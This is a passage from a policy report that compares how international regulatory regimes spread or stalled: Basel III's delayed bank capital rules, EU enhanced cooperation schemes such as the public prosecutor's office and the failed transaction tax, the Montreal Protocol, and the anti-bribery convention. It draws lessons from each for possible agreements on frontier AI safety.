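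New rules on market risk, the danger that the shares, bonds and derivatives a bank trades will lose value, were to start on the same date and have caused the most trouble. The Committee adopted them separately in January 2016 and published the final version in January 2019.

| Decision | What changed | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee's governors, March 2020 | Start of the package and the market-risk rules moved from 2022 to 2023, full floor from 2027 to 2028 | The pandemic |
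| UK, September 2023 | Start moved from January to July 2025 | More time for banks to prepare |
| EU, July 2024 | Market-risk rules moved from 2025 to 2026 | Delay in the US and elsewhere |
| UK, September 2024 | Start moved to January 2026 | More time for banks to prepare |
| UK, January 2025 | Start moved to January 2027 | Uncertainty about US rules |
| Canada, February 2025 | Floor stays at 67.5 percent until further notice | Uncertainty about other countries' timing |
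| EU, June 2025 | Market-risk rules moved to 2027 | Lack of progress elsewhere |
| UK, 2025 | Market-risk models moved to 2028 | Uncertainty about US rules |
| EU, June 2026 | Market-risk rules start in 2027, with relief until the end of 2029 | Delays and departures in the US and UK |

The pandemic explains the first delay, which moved the Committee's date to 2023. The EU and the UK then each slipped to 2025 because they took longer over their own rules. Most of the later postponements were linked to delay in the United States, which had a domestic cause. In July 2023 the US agencies proposed raising the largest banks' requirements by 19 percent, and banks, small businesses and nonprofits complained that this would cut lending (Roland, *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks*, 2026). A 2024 revision lowered the increase to 9 percent (EconoTimes, *Federal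 Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026), but that plan did not become law either.

Because the EU had doubts about the Americans, its 2024 act allowed the European Commission to postpone the market-risk rules for up to two years, and to soften them for up to three, if other countries departed significantly from the standard. The Commission used both powers in full. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) explains that the drafters singled out these rules because banks can easily sell trading services across borders. It also describes a less obvious disadvantage of moving early. Few countries had adopted the new models, so data vendors had done little to develop the price data that banks need to run them, which made the requirement more burdensome than the drafters had expected.

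Japan and Canada had applied the market-risk rules by mid-2024 without waiting for other countries, which showed that a large economy could go ahead. The European Commission gave more weight to the countries whose banks compete most directly with Europe's. Canada's later decision to freeze its output floor suggests that it, too, would wait only so long for other countries to follow.

### Where the package stands in December 2026

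The US rules are close to final. Schroeder (2026), in *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*, reported on December 1 that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expected a vote that month. The agencies' proposal, published in March, set no start date (Bautzer and Wilkes 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*).

The US proposal, together with related changes, would lower common equity requirements for the largest American banks by about 4.8 percent, or $42.1 billion, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (2026). The Basel part alone would raise them by about 1.4 percent, but a smaller surcharge for the eight biggest banks, a looser limit on total borrowing and planned changes to the stress tests would more than offset that increase. The proposal is stricter than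 Basel on lending, where it bans internal models. On trading, it keeps the models and drops the output floor. The standard formula would put a ceiling on a bank's required capital.

Michael Barr, who had led the 2023 effort, cast the only dissenting vote on the Federal Reserve's board. He counted more than 20 significant weakenings of the Basel standard and feared they would start a "race to the bottom", as Banking Dive reported. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) states that overall capital would fall only modestly and stay far above its level before the crisis. In a statement released the same day, the Federal Reserve (2026) added that many existing requirements had reduced lending and pushed business towards less regulated firms. Both sides may be right, since the proposal can loosen the rules and still leave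 banks much safer than they were in 2007.

The EU has applied everything except the market-risk rules since January 2025. Its output floor started at 50 percent and is due to reach 72.5 percent in 2030. The market-risk rules should follow in January 2027, unless the European Parliament or the member governments objected during a review that could last until early December. For the first three years, any bank whose requirement would rise can apply a multiplier that offsets the increase. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe, a banking lobby, welcomed the multiplier for that reason (AFME, 2026). If the rules take effect on schedule, no bank will need more capital for market risk because of them until 2030. This differs from mock compliance because the Commission announced it openly, but the effect on capital is similar.

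The UK plans to start in January 2027 with an output floor of 60 percent, let banks use the new market-risk models from 2028 and reach the full floor in 2030. In November 2026 the Bank of England also proposed lowering major banks' capital requirements by about half a percentage point of risk-weighted assets (Dow Jones, *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements*, 2026).

The American changes are already influencing Britain and the EU. British regulators were trying to follow the Federal Reserve's changes to the market-risk models by September (Wilkes, 2026, *PRA struggles to follow Fed’s FRTB modelling moves*). The EU planned to begin work on its own permanent changes, which Wilkes (2026, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*) linked to the aim of competing on equal terms with the United States.

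### How much was the phase-in responsible for?

Both the 2010 and 2017 parts of Basel III had annual steps. Countries completed the 2010 part on time, but the 2017 part is still incomplete nine years later, so the steps alone cannot explain the first part's success. They did give weak banks time to build capital from profits instead of cutting back their lending. But a long timetable also gives opponents time to organise, and governments may change before the last step. Two American administrations, for example, proposed opposite changes to the 2017 part.

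The 2008 crisis probably explains more of the rise in standards than phasing does. Governments on both sides of the Atlantic had just paid for bank rescues, and for a while they feared another collapse more than losing business to foreign rivals. The first accord had also followed a debt crisis. By 2023 the fear of another collapse had faded, and American banks campaigned against higher requirements with some success.

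Market access explains how the accords spread, especially to smaller countries that needed to do business in New York or London. It cannot hold the United States to the standard, because other countries are unlikely to shut American banks out over weak capital. Access to the US market had drawn other countries up to the standard in 1988, but the United States later became the laggard they waited for. In the ten-actor example, this is like the owner of the valuable market dropping its own safeguard while the others consider how much business they would lose by keeping theirs. The EU's delays support this reading. It went ahead with the lending rules, where customers are mostly local, but held back the trading rules, where customers can easily move.

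Cooperation among supervisors gave every country the same definitions and put pressure on countries that departed from them, though only those willing to change did so. Cooperation may matter more for sustaining the system than for correcting these departures. In *Basel Under Siege*, Christie expects the Basel process to outlast an American pullback because it is slow and technical, and because no government gains much from riskier banks.

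Basel succeeded in bringing outsiders in and greatly raised the written standard. Countries applied it unevenly, though, and the EU showed that a large member could ignore a bad compliance grade for a decade. The pioneers have kept the 7 percent requirement they reached in 2019, but the United States and the UK are cutting back what they had added to it. Basel therefore raised the core requirement and kept it from falling back, but it worked much less well for the 2017 package and the market-risk rules.

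Frontier AI developers would start from a weaker position than banks did. Before the first accord, banks published audited accounts, and supervisors had the legal power to inspect their books, including through examiners stationed inside the largest banks. The negotiators had to agree on a definition of capital and a percentage. AI has no comparable unit, and two developers can test for the same dangerous ability with different tasks and different amounts of effort, so an outsider cannot turn their results into ratios and compare them. Even with far better data, banks' own models differed by up to 2 percentage points on identical loans.

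Governments also have a selfish reason to regulate their banks, because a failing bank usually hurts its home country first. This led Switzerland to exceed the international minimum without waiting for other countries. A dangerous AI model may do most of its damage in another country, so a government has less reason to be strict alone.

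## Has EU enhanced cooperation drawn in the states that stayed out?

Enhanced cooperation lets a group of EU states adopt laws without the rest. Unlike the Basel accords, these laws are enforced by courts. Governments have used the procedure six times since 2010, so we can see which states stayed out, which joined later and how long they took.

### How the procedure works

Most EU laws start as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, and need the approval of the Council, where ministers from the 27 member governments vote. In some fields, including tax and family law, every government has a veto. Enhanced cooperation lets a group of states go ahead despite a veto. Article 20 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* allows it only as a last resort, when the Union as a whole cannot reach the goal within a reasonable period, and requires at least nine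 participating states.

Those states first send the Commission a request describing what they want to do. If the Commission agrees, it makes a proposal. The European Parliament must consent, and the full Council then authorises the group, normally by a qualified majority (15 of the 27 states, with 65 percent of the EU's population). The participants adopt the rules only after this authorisation. Other states can sit in on the discussions but cannot vote. The rules bind only the participants, who also pay for them.

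Under Articles 326 to 334 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, a member state can ask to join an enhanced cooperation at any time, and the Commission has four months to confirm its participation or set out what the state still has to do. The Commission and the participating states must also encourage as many others as possible to join.

Several of these rules correspond to devices from treaty theory. The requirement that at least nine states take part is a minimum participation clause. A newcomer must accept everything the group has already adopted, so it cannot demand a weaker standard as a condition of joining. Downs and colleagues recommended this protection for founders. But the treaty also forbids the group to discriminate in trade against outsiders or distort competition. This rules out the trade restrictions Barrett considered for climate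 treaties, so the group must attract outsiders mainly through whatever benefits the measure itself gives its members.

Governments wrote enhanced cooperation into the Treaty of Amsterdam, which they signed in 1997 while preparing to admit many new members. According to Philippart, in *Defragmenting the Single Market through ‘Enhanced Cooperation’*, they wanted to avoid a return to the paralysis of the 1980s and to stop groups of states from making EU-related policy outside the EU, as five of them had done in 1985 with the Schengen agreement. The original version required a majority of member states and left each government a veto. Later treaties removed the veto, except in foreign policy, and set the minimum at eight states and then nine. The first group started in 2010, and Böttner (2022), in *The Instrument of Enhanced Cooperation*, noted that states had used the procedure only a few times.

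Enhanced cooperation may have had more effect than a count of its uses suggests. Philippart argues that the prospect of it led reluctant governments to accept the European Arrest Warrant in 2002 and an energy tax directive in 2003, because they feared being left behind. But Philippart is a Commission official who wants governments to use the procedure more often, and it is hard to prove why a government gave way.

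### Six groups and nine late joiners

| Scheme | Founding members | Later joiners | Members in 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law governing cross-border divorces | 14 (2010) | Lithuania (2012), Greece (2014), Estonia (2016) | 17 | In force since 2012 |
| Unitary patent and its court | 25 (2011), including the UK | Italy (2015) | 25 | In force since June 2023, but only in the 18 states that have ratified the court agreement |
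| Financial transaction tax | 11 (2013) | None; Estonia left in 2016 | None | Never took effect; proposal withdrawn in October 2026 |
| Property regimes of international couples | 18 (2016) | None | 18 | In force since January 2019 |
| European Public Prosecutor's Office | 20 (2017) | Netherlands and Malta (2018), Poland and Sweden (2024), Hungary (2026) | 25 | At work since June 2021; ordinary EU law since August 2026 |
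| Loan to Ukraine | 24 (2026) | None by April 2026 | 24 | Up to €90 billion for 2026 and 2027 |

The patent has the same number of members as at the start because Italy joined and the UK left the EU.

Four of the schemes took effect and have had years to attract outsiders. Today's 27 member states began with 32 gaps in those four, where a gap is one state outside one scheme. The count includes Croatia, which joined the EU only in 2013. States have since filled nine of the gaps (28 percent), five of them by joining the prosecutor's office. The median time from a group's founding to a state joining was about four and a half years. The Netherlands and Malta joined after ten months, and Hungary after almost nine years. Three of the 23 remaining gaps are Denmark's, because its opt-out from EU justice policy keeps it out of every scheme except the patent and the loan.

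### Why the late joiners joined

Before the unitary patent, an inventor who wanted protection across Europe had to secure it country by country, often paying for translations. A single unitary patent, in English, French or German, covers all the states that apply it. Italy and Spain objected to the language rule and challenged it in the EU's Court of Justice. The court dismissed their case in 2013 and a second one from Spain in May 2015, and Italy asked to join two months later. By then Italy had little prospect of changing the rule, and staying out only meant that inventors had to keep paying separately for protection there.

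Spain faced the same situation and stayed out, perhaps because it loses little by doing so. A Spanish company can obtain a unitary patent for the participating states just as a German one can. Poland was a founding member of the scheme but never signed the agreement on the patent court, out of concern that the system would harm its economy. Six other members signed but have not ratified. The unitary patent does not apply in those seven states, so it covers only 18 of the scheme's 25 members.

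The European Public Prosecutor's Office investigates fraud against the EU budget, which only national prosecutors could pursue before. It was handling more than 3,600 cases at the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Hungary approved to join European Public Prosecutor's Office* (2026). In the Netherlands, Poland and Hungary, a new government decided to join. Donald Tusk's government in Poland applied about three weeks after taking office in December 2023. The Commission confirmed Poland's participation on February 29, 2024, the same day it cleared the way for the country to receive up to €137 billion in EU funds that had been blocked over the rule of law. Sweden moved more gradually. Its parliament objected to the plan in 2013, its prime minister announced in 2019 that the country intended to join, and it applied in 2024.

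Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary refused to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, citing sovereignty, the constitution and the other countries that were staying out, according to Telex's *Hungary joins European Public Prosecutor's Office* (2026). The last argument weakened as each new country joined. Orbán's successor, Péter Magyar, applied in May 2026, on the same visit to the Commission's president that produced a deal to release €16.4 billion in frozen EU funds. Joining was not officially a condition of the deal.

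Magyar's government also asked for the office to have jurisdiction over offences committed since June 2021, which is more than a symbolic commitment. The office can start work in Hungary once the Council appoints a Hungarian prosecutor, according to EPPO's *Hungary*.

Only Denmark and Ireland, which both have opt-outs in the EU treaties, now remain outside the office. As a result, its founding regulation became ordinary EU law on August 2, 2026, and Wahl, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, points out that every country that joins the EU from now on will have to take part. Telex reports that Ireland expects to finish the legislation it needs to join the office by 2027. This is the closest enhanced cooperation has come to a ratchet, because an obligation that 20 states chose is now a condition of joining the EU.

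The two family-law schemes have attracted far fewer states. Sweden objected that the divorce rules could oblige its courts to apply foreign laws that make divorce harder. Poland and Hungary opposed the property rules because they feared having to recognise same-sex couples. Years of smooth operation in other states do not resolve these objections. Greece joined the divorce scheme in 2014, but this does not show that the scheme won over an opponent, because Greece had been among the first to request it and withdrew before it began.

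Another group of states may use enhanced cooperation on family law. On December 4, 2026, ministers recorded that they could not agree unanimously on recognising parenthood across borders, which allows a smaller group to go ahead (Council of the EU, *Recognition of parenthood*, 2026). The states that want to do so still have to send the Commission a request (The Brussels Times, *EU nations divided on parenthood rules as 9 states signal own pact*, 2026).

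### Why the transaction tax never took effect

In September 2011 the Commission proposed a small tax on financial trades across the EU, partly so that banks would help pay for the financial crisis. Britain and Sweden opposed it. Sweden had taxed share trading in the 1980s, and by 1990 more than half of the trading in Swedish shares had moved to London. Sweden abolished the tax in 1991.

Eleven states, including Germany, France, Italy and Spain, decided to go ahead with a financial transaction tax without the others, and the Council authorised them in January 2013. Baert's *Financial transaction tax (FTT)* lists the proposed minimum rates as 0.1 percent on most trades and 0.01 percent on derivatives.

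Many traders work on margins smaller than these rates. A dealer in Frankfurt who buys €10 million of bonds and resells them at a margin of 0.01 percent earns €1,000, but would owe €10,000 in tax on the purchase and another €10,000 on the sale. The dealer would have to raise the margin more than twentyfold or give up the business, while a dealer in London trading with customers outside the eleven states could often avoid the tax.

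The Commission tried to prevent this leakage. Its 2013 proposal taxed a trade, wherever it took place, if either party was based in a participating state or the security came from an issuer there. Moving a trading desk to London would not have been enough to avoid the tax. But the rule gave foreign banks a reason to avoid customers in the eleven states, and it angered governments outside the group because it applied to trades in their markets. Britain went to the Court of Justice, which dismissed the case in 2014 because the participants had not yet adopted a tax. The Council's own lawyers had concluded in September 2013 that the proposal was illegal, partly because it exceeded the participants' power to tax. The Commission expected derivatives trading to shrink by well over half. Finance ministries also worried about paying more to borrow, since the tax covered trading in government bonds.

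In May 2014 ten of the eleven, all except Slovenia, agreed to begin with a tax on shares and some derivatives by January 2016. This reduced the relocation risk but created a disagreement over revenue. A tax on the shares of domestic companies is hard to escape because it can apply wherever the shares are traded. Britain has long taxed purchases of UK shares without losing its stock market. But such a tax raises the most in countries with many large listed companies. Estonia has few, and it left the group in March 2016.

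A country can also tax financial transactions without joining a group. France introduced its own tax in 2012, Italy in 2013 and Spain in 2021, and RegFollower reports that at least seven member states now have one, without coordinating scope or rates. France and Italy were collecting revenue while the joint talks continued. In 2019 Germany proposed a joint tax limited to shares in large domestic companies, and Austria rejected it because it would have hit ordinary savers and spared speculators. The broad tax needed partners and would have driven business away. The narrow tax avoided that problem but offered countries little that they could not get alone.

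The voting rule made the disagreement harder to settle. Tax measures need unanimity, so enhanced cooperation removed the vetoes of the sixteen states outside the group but kept those of the eleven inside it. The participants could have switched to majority voting, but only by a unanimous decision. Each departure also put the remaining states at a greater disadvantage, because one more neighbour could take their business. After Estonia left, ten remained, one more than the minimum needed to start a group.

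In June 2023 the Commission said the prospects of agreement were limited. It formally withdrew the proposal in October 2026, more than thirteen years after the Council had authorised the group, and no other state had joined by then. According to Accountancy Europe (2026), the tax commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, had called the plan to withdraw this and several other tax proposals pragmatic, but had asked officials to study enhanced cooperation for one of the others, a tax allowance for companies that raise equity.

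Because no joint tax ever took effect, nobody knows how much trading would have moved elsewhere. Governments feared relocation enough to narrow the tax, and then could not agree on how to share the remaining revenue.

### Comparison with the euro and Schengen

The euro and Schengen both began with fewer states and grew much larger, but reluctant states changing their minds does not fully explain the growth of either. The euro started with 11 states in 1999 and has had 21 since Bulgaria adopted it in January 2026. Nine of the ten later joiners entered the EU after 1999 and accepted a duty to adopt the euro when they did. Of the four member states outside at the start, only Greece has since joined, and it had wanted to from the beginning but did not yet qualify. Voters in Denmark and Sweden rejected the currency in referendums, and Britain never adopted it. Schengen started with five states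 in 1985 and had 29 countries by January 2025, 25 of them in the EU. Romania and Bulgaria wanted to join and, in the Commission's view, met the technical conditions in 2011, but other governments blocked them from full membership until 2025.

### Does the type of benefit predict who joins?

Schengen best fits Kölliker's prediction that benefits that members can deny to outsiders draw reluctant states in. Travellers from a country outside it queue at the border, and the members decide who may enter. Italy's decision to join the unitary patent also fits, as does Spain's refusal, since Spanish companies can get much of the benefit without Spain taking part.

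The transaction tax fits as an extreme case of a benefit open to all, because outsiders stood to gain business from it as well as avoid its cost. The loan to Ukraine also fits so far. Its benefit to European security reaches all 27 states, but the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia bear none of the financial obligations. EU leaders agreed to this exemption in December 2025, and the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/467* (2026) includes it. The other states accepted this open free-riding to get the loan through. Even then, Hungary held up a related change to the EU budget, which needed all 27 votes, until April 2026. The Council then approved €45 billion for the year with the support of all 24 participants, as EUbusiness reported.

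The prosecutor's office does not fit this pattern. A better-protected EU budget benefits every member state, including those outside the office, yet every state without an opt-out has joined. Philippart suggests that criminals move their VAT fraud to countries where the office has no jurisdiction. If so, leakage would work in reverse, and each new member would leave the remaining outsiders worse off. Concern about displaced fraud may have influenced some governments, but accession dates follow elections in the Netherlands, Poland and Hungary more closely than any pattern in fraud.

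In family law, Kölliker's distinction fails in the other direction, because fewer states have joined than it would predict. The schemes give couples and courts in participating states clearer rules at little cost, and courts in outside states lack those rules. Yet only three of the 22 outsiders, again counting a state once for each scheme, have joined. The distinction works reasonably well when a government stays out because of cost. It explains little when a government objects on principle, and in those cases the state tends to join only after voters have replaced the government.

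### Why AI developers cannot copy the model

EU states share institutions that companies and most other countries lack. The Court of Justice settled the legal challenges to the patent and can enforce the rules against a participant that ignores them. The Commission checks whether a newcomer meets the conditions. The EU budget gave Poland and Hungary a financial reason to repair relations with the Commission, although joining the prosecutor's office was not a formal condition for recovering their funds. The same governments also bargain over hundreds of other matters, so a state that refuses to cooperate on one may suffer for it on another.

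An AI developer that stays out of a safety agreement faces none of this unless a government or a large customer imposes it. The transaction tax is probably the more relevant precedent for obligations that cost a developer business, because the EU had all these institutions and still could not get eleven willing states to adopt it. A median wait of four and a half years may be tolerable for patent law, but it is too long for AI, where developers replace their leading models within months.

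## What made other pioneer-led regimes spread or stall?

In 1977 the United States went first on two problems. In August, Congress wrote into law a ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in aerosol sprays. Scientists suspected these cheap, stable chemicals of destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In December, Congress made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials.

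The ozone treaty took ten years to reach and every country eventually joined it, while the bribery treaty took twenty years and few of its members enforce it vigorously. The American chemical and nuclear power industries also tried to raise their own standards after disasters, and the nuclear operators have achieved much more than the chemical makers.

### The ozone treaty

The early ozone pioneers banned only what was easy to replace. Pump sprays could replace aerosol cans at little cost, and Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries banned CFC aerosols in 1978. Germany called unsuccessfully for a ban across the European Community. When the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed in 1980 to freeze other uses, such as refrigeration, American industry blocked it. Around 1981 manufacturers also stopped researching replacements for CFCs, because they expected the replacements to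 cost two to five times as much and saw little sign of regulation (Dugoua 2023, *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*).

In September 1987, two years after scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. Developed countries agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by 1998. Forty-six countries, including all the major producers, signed at first. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* cites this as evidence that a treaty can start with a few key partners and expand. A minimum participation clause kept the treaty from taking effect until countries responsible for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

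The treaty also penalised staying out. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also had to ban imports of listed products that contained CFCs. A non-member without a CFC factory would lose its supply of refrigerant, while one with a factory could keep producing CFCs but no longer sell them to members. Each new member shrank the market left to outsiders, so the incentive to join grew as more countries joined.

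Non-members could keep trading if they showed that they met the treaty's limits, so the penalty depended on their conduct rather than their membership. A member that rejects a later control counts as a non-member for that substance and loses a member's trading rights for it.

The drafters also considered a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvent. Members decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. A customs officer can test the gas in a refrigerator but cannot tell how a factory washed a circuit board. The California effect is also limited to standards that can be checked on the product itself.

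### Time and money for poorer countries

Trade restrictions were less of a threat to China and India, which could make their own CFCs and expected their people to buy many more refrigerators. The original treaty let a developing country delay each step by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms per person and stayed below that level (Ozone Secretariat, *Article 5*). The treaty also promised help with new technology, but didn't specify an amount of money.

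In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2025 the fund had approved about $4.5 billion in spending, or roughly $130 million a year, and its projects had reached 144 countries, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. This is a small sum for a worldwide change in industrial chemicals.

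Membership of the Montreal Protocol became universal in 2009. Barrett argued in 1999 that the trade restrictions had solved the enforcement problem. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, modelled ratification as a game in which each government's decision can speed up or delay the others'. Dugoua reads Wagner's results as showing that the trade measures encouraged full participation. The effect of the trade measures is harder to separate from that of the fund, because both were in place within a few years of each other and the cost of replacing CFCs was falling.

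### How the controls tightened

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets members tighten the limits on a substance already under control without each country ratifying the change, which it calls an adjustment. Members must first try to agree by consensus. If that fails, they can pass the adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The adjustment binds every member, normally six months after the official notice. For example, most of one set of adjustments adopted on December 7, 1995, took effect on August 5, 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

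In 1990 members of the Montreal Protocol replaced the original target of halving CFC use with a complete phase-out by 2000. In 1992, after reports that ozone damage was accelerating, they moved the deadline up to January 1996, as Down To Earth's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* reported. Developing countries had until 2010. The members have never held a formal vote. In July 2026 officials hoped to avoid one over the membership of a committee, and the members agreed by acclamation (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*).

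Adding new substances to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment that countries must ratify. Every amendment before 2016 has 197 ratifications. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), had 173 by July 2026. HFCs came into wide use as replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals. They don't deplete ozone but trap a great deal of heat, so their spread added to global warming. The ban on trading HFCs with countries outside the amendment starts only in 2033, which gives those countries little reason to ratify soon. Even so, almost all parties have met their first targets, and world production and consumption peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

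### Did cheap substitutes make it easy?

A common explanation for the Montreal Protocol's success is that the industry already had substitutes. If so, the treaty would fit Barrett's pessimistic theory that countries agree only to what costs them little. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives, so an agreement largely served their interests.

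Dugoua tested this by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 leading candidates to replace CFCs. There were few before 1987, and the trend was flat. After the treaty, patents rose by about 400 percent and articles by about 500 percent, compared with a control group of industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. A second method, which combined the control chemicals into a closer match for the CFC substitutes, gave smaller increases of about 135 percent for patents and 180 percent for articles.

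Patent filings rose gradually after the treaty was signed. If companies had been keeping earlier discoveries secret, they should have rushed to file, so secrecy probably doesn't explain the rise. Consumer pressure probably doesn't either, because patents on chemicals that never appear in consumer products rose about as much as the rest.

The study is less able to rule out the influence of scientific evidence. In March 1988 researchers established that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole, and DuPont, the largest producer, announced that month that it would stop making them. Patents on substitutes rose significantly only from 1989. Companies may have been responding to the evidence of damage as well as to the treaty, though the treaty set the deadlines.

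Pump sprays, recycling and more careful use allowed large early cuts at low cost. Refrigeration and air conditioning needed chemicals that were known in the laboratory but that nobody had produced cheaply on a large scale or fully tested for safety. The pioneers of 1978 acted alone where substitutes were cheap, and the harder uses had to wait for a binding agreement. The agreement's first target was modest enough for industry to accept, and it prompted research that made the next target cheaper to meet. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* adds that the industry was divided, because some companies were already patenting newer chemicals and stood to gain from a treaty that spread them worldwide.

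### The treaty's weak points

The Montreal Protocol negotiations may have encouraged extra pollution beforehand. Countries expected to cut from a past level, so a higher level would make their targets easier to meet. Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, found evidence that producers responded to this incentive, raising world output.

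Governments report their own production and consumption, but scientists can check the totals by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Atmospheric measurements still indicate higher emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making refrigerants, than countries report. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the members responded in November 2026 by encouraging countries to share their measurements voluntarily.

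The same meeting set the fund's budget for 2027 to 2029 at $695 million, down from $965 million for the previous three years. Only $360 million of it is new money. The treaty's technical panel had estimated that the fund needed at least $1.28 billion. The United States and other donors called that estimate inflated and pointed to money the fund had not spent. Sanctions are rare, and members did not suspend any country's right to trade in a controlled group of chemicals until November 2025, when they suspended North Korea's. Members have nevertheless phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting chemicals.

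### Bribery, where restraint hands business to a rival

Suppose two companies bid for a contract worth $10 million in profit, and the official who awards it wants a $2 million bribe. If the law stops one company from paying, the other can pay, win the contract and keep $8 million. As in the ten-actor example, every actor that holds back loses business to those that do not.

The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 followed the Watergate investigations, after more than 400 companies had admitted to questionable payments totaling over $300 million. Researchers disagree about whether the law hurt American business. In 1984 the business scholar John Graham found no sign that it had reduced American exports to countries where bribery was common, but Hines (1995), in *Forbidden Payment*, found that American business activity in such countries declined after 1977.

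Companies that could no longer pay foreign bribes wanted the same ban applied to rivals that still could. In 1988 Congress told the president to seek an agreement within the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Several European governments still allowed companies to deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income. After a run of corruption scandals in Europe in the 1990s, OECD members and a few other countries signed the Anti-Bribery Convention in December 1997. It took effect in 1999, once enough of the largest exporters had ratified it. By 2025 it had 46 members, not including China or India.

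Many governments that signed the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention have done little since. *Exporting Corruption*, a 2022 report by the campaign group Transparency International, rated 47 large exporters, including a few outside the convention. Only the United States and Switzerland were actively enforcing their laws against foreign bribery, compared with four countries in 2020 and seven in 2018. Twenty did little or nothing. The ratings depend partly on how many cases prosecutors bring, so a country with few bribes to prosecute would also score badly, but a drop in bribery is hard to credit as the reason for the decline.

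The convention relies on peer review. Officials from other member states examine each country's laws and cases, and the country cannot block the report. Peer review has sometimes worked. In December 2006 Britain dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by the defence company BAE Systems. The OECD's reviewers criticised the decision and Britain's outdated laws, and Parliament passed a much stricter Bribery Act in 2010.

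American prosecutors probably did more to spread enforcement of foreign bribery laws, because they can charge foreign companies that list shares in the United States. In 2008 the German company Siemens paid about $1.6 billion to settle American and German bribery cases. *The Long Arm of the Law* (Kaczmarek and Newman 2011) found that a country was about twenty times as likely to start enforcing its own foreign bribery law once the United States had brought a case involving that country. Yet the United States itself enforced its law weakly for most of the first 25 years, bringing only a handful of cases a year until the 2000s.

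Stricter enforcement can also push bribery towards companies it does not reach. In *Leakage in International Regulatory Regimes*, Chapman and colleagues (2021) used surveys of foreign companies in Vietnam. They found that companies from countries outside the OECD's anti-bribery convention paid more bribes when the OECD tightened its monitoring.

### When the pioneer retreats

On February 10, 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening new foreign bribery investigations for 180 days and to review existing ones. He argued in the order that enforcement put American companies at a disadvantage against foreign rivals. In April prosecutors dropped a case against two former executives of Cognizant, a technology services company, shortly before trial. New guidelines in June allowed enforcement to resume but gave priority to bribery linked to drug cartels, to national security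 or to losses by identifiable American companies.

American companies had made the same complaint in the 1970s, and by 2025 forty-five other countries had promised to ban foreign bribery. The disadvantage remained because so few of those countries prosecuted it. A pioneer whose followers sign but do not enforce still bears most of the disadvantage and has a reason to pull back.

Under the convention, governments must not let "considerations of national economic interest" influence bribery cases. The order came close to making that interest the test for enforcement, and other members could not do much about it. But the law remained in force, and a later administration can prosecute payments made during the pause, since the usual time limit is five years. In March 2025 the main anti-corruption prosecutors of Britain, France and Switzerland formed a joint task force. Once a pioneer has brought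 others in, some of them can keep enforcing after it retreats, although none of these three countries has matched the American record of large penalties.

### Responsible Care, a standard without sanctions

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The chemical industry feared strict new laws and a loss of public trust that would hurt every company, including the careful ones. Canadian producers started a programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and the American trade association adopted it in 1988. To remain members of the association, companies had to promise to follow codes on preventing pollution, running plants safely and informing neighbours. Until the 2000s they assessed their own progress, and the association did not expel anyone for falling short.

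King and Lenox (2000) evaluated the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. American law requires large plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so the researchers could compare members with non-members. They used reports from 1987 to 1996 for about 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by how toxic it is and compared each plant's releases with those expected for its size and type. Both groups became cleaner, but members improved more slowly.

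Companies that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to join, perhaps because membership improved their reputation at little cost. This selection effect could explain a difference in pollution levels between members and non-members. It explains slower improvement among members less well, since dirty plants should have had more cheap reductions available.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later tried harder to separate the effect of joining from the kind of company that joins. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Their study period, 1988 to 2001, also came before any outside checks. In a companion paper, however, they found that the programme cut accidents by more than two thirds. An accident can injure a company's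 own workers and shut its plant, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on others. A voluntary programme may therefore help companies improve where doing so already serves their interests, and do little elsewhere.

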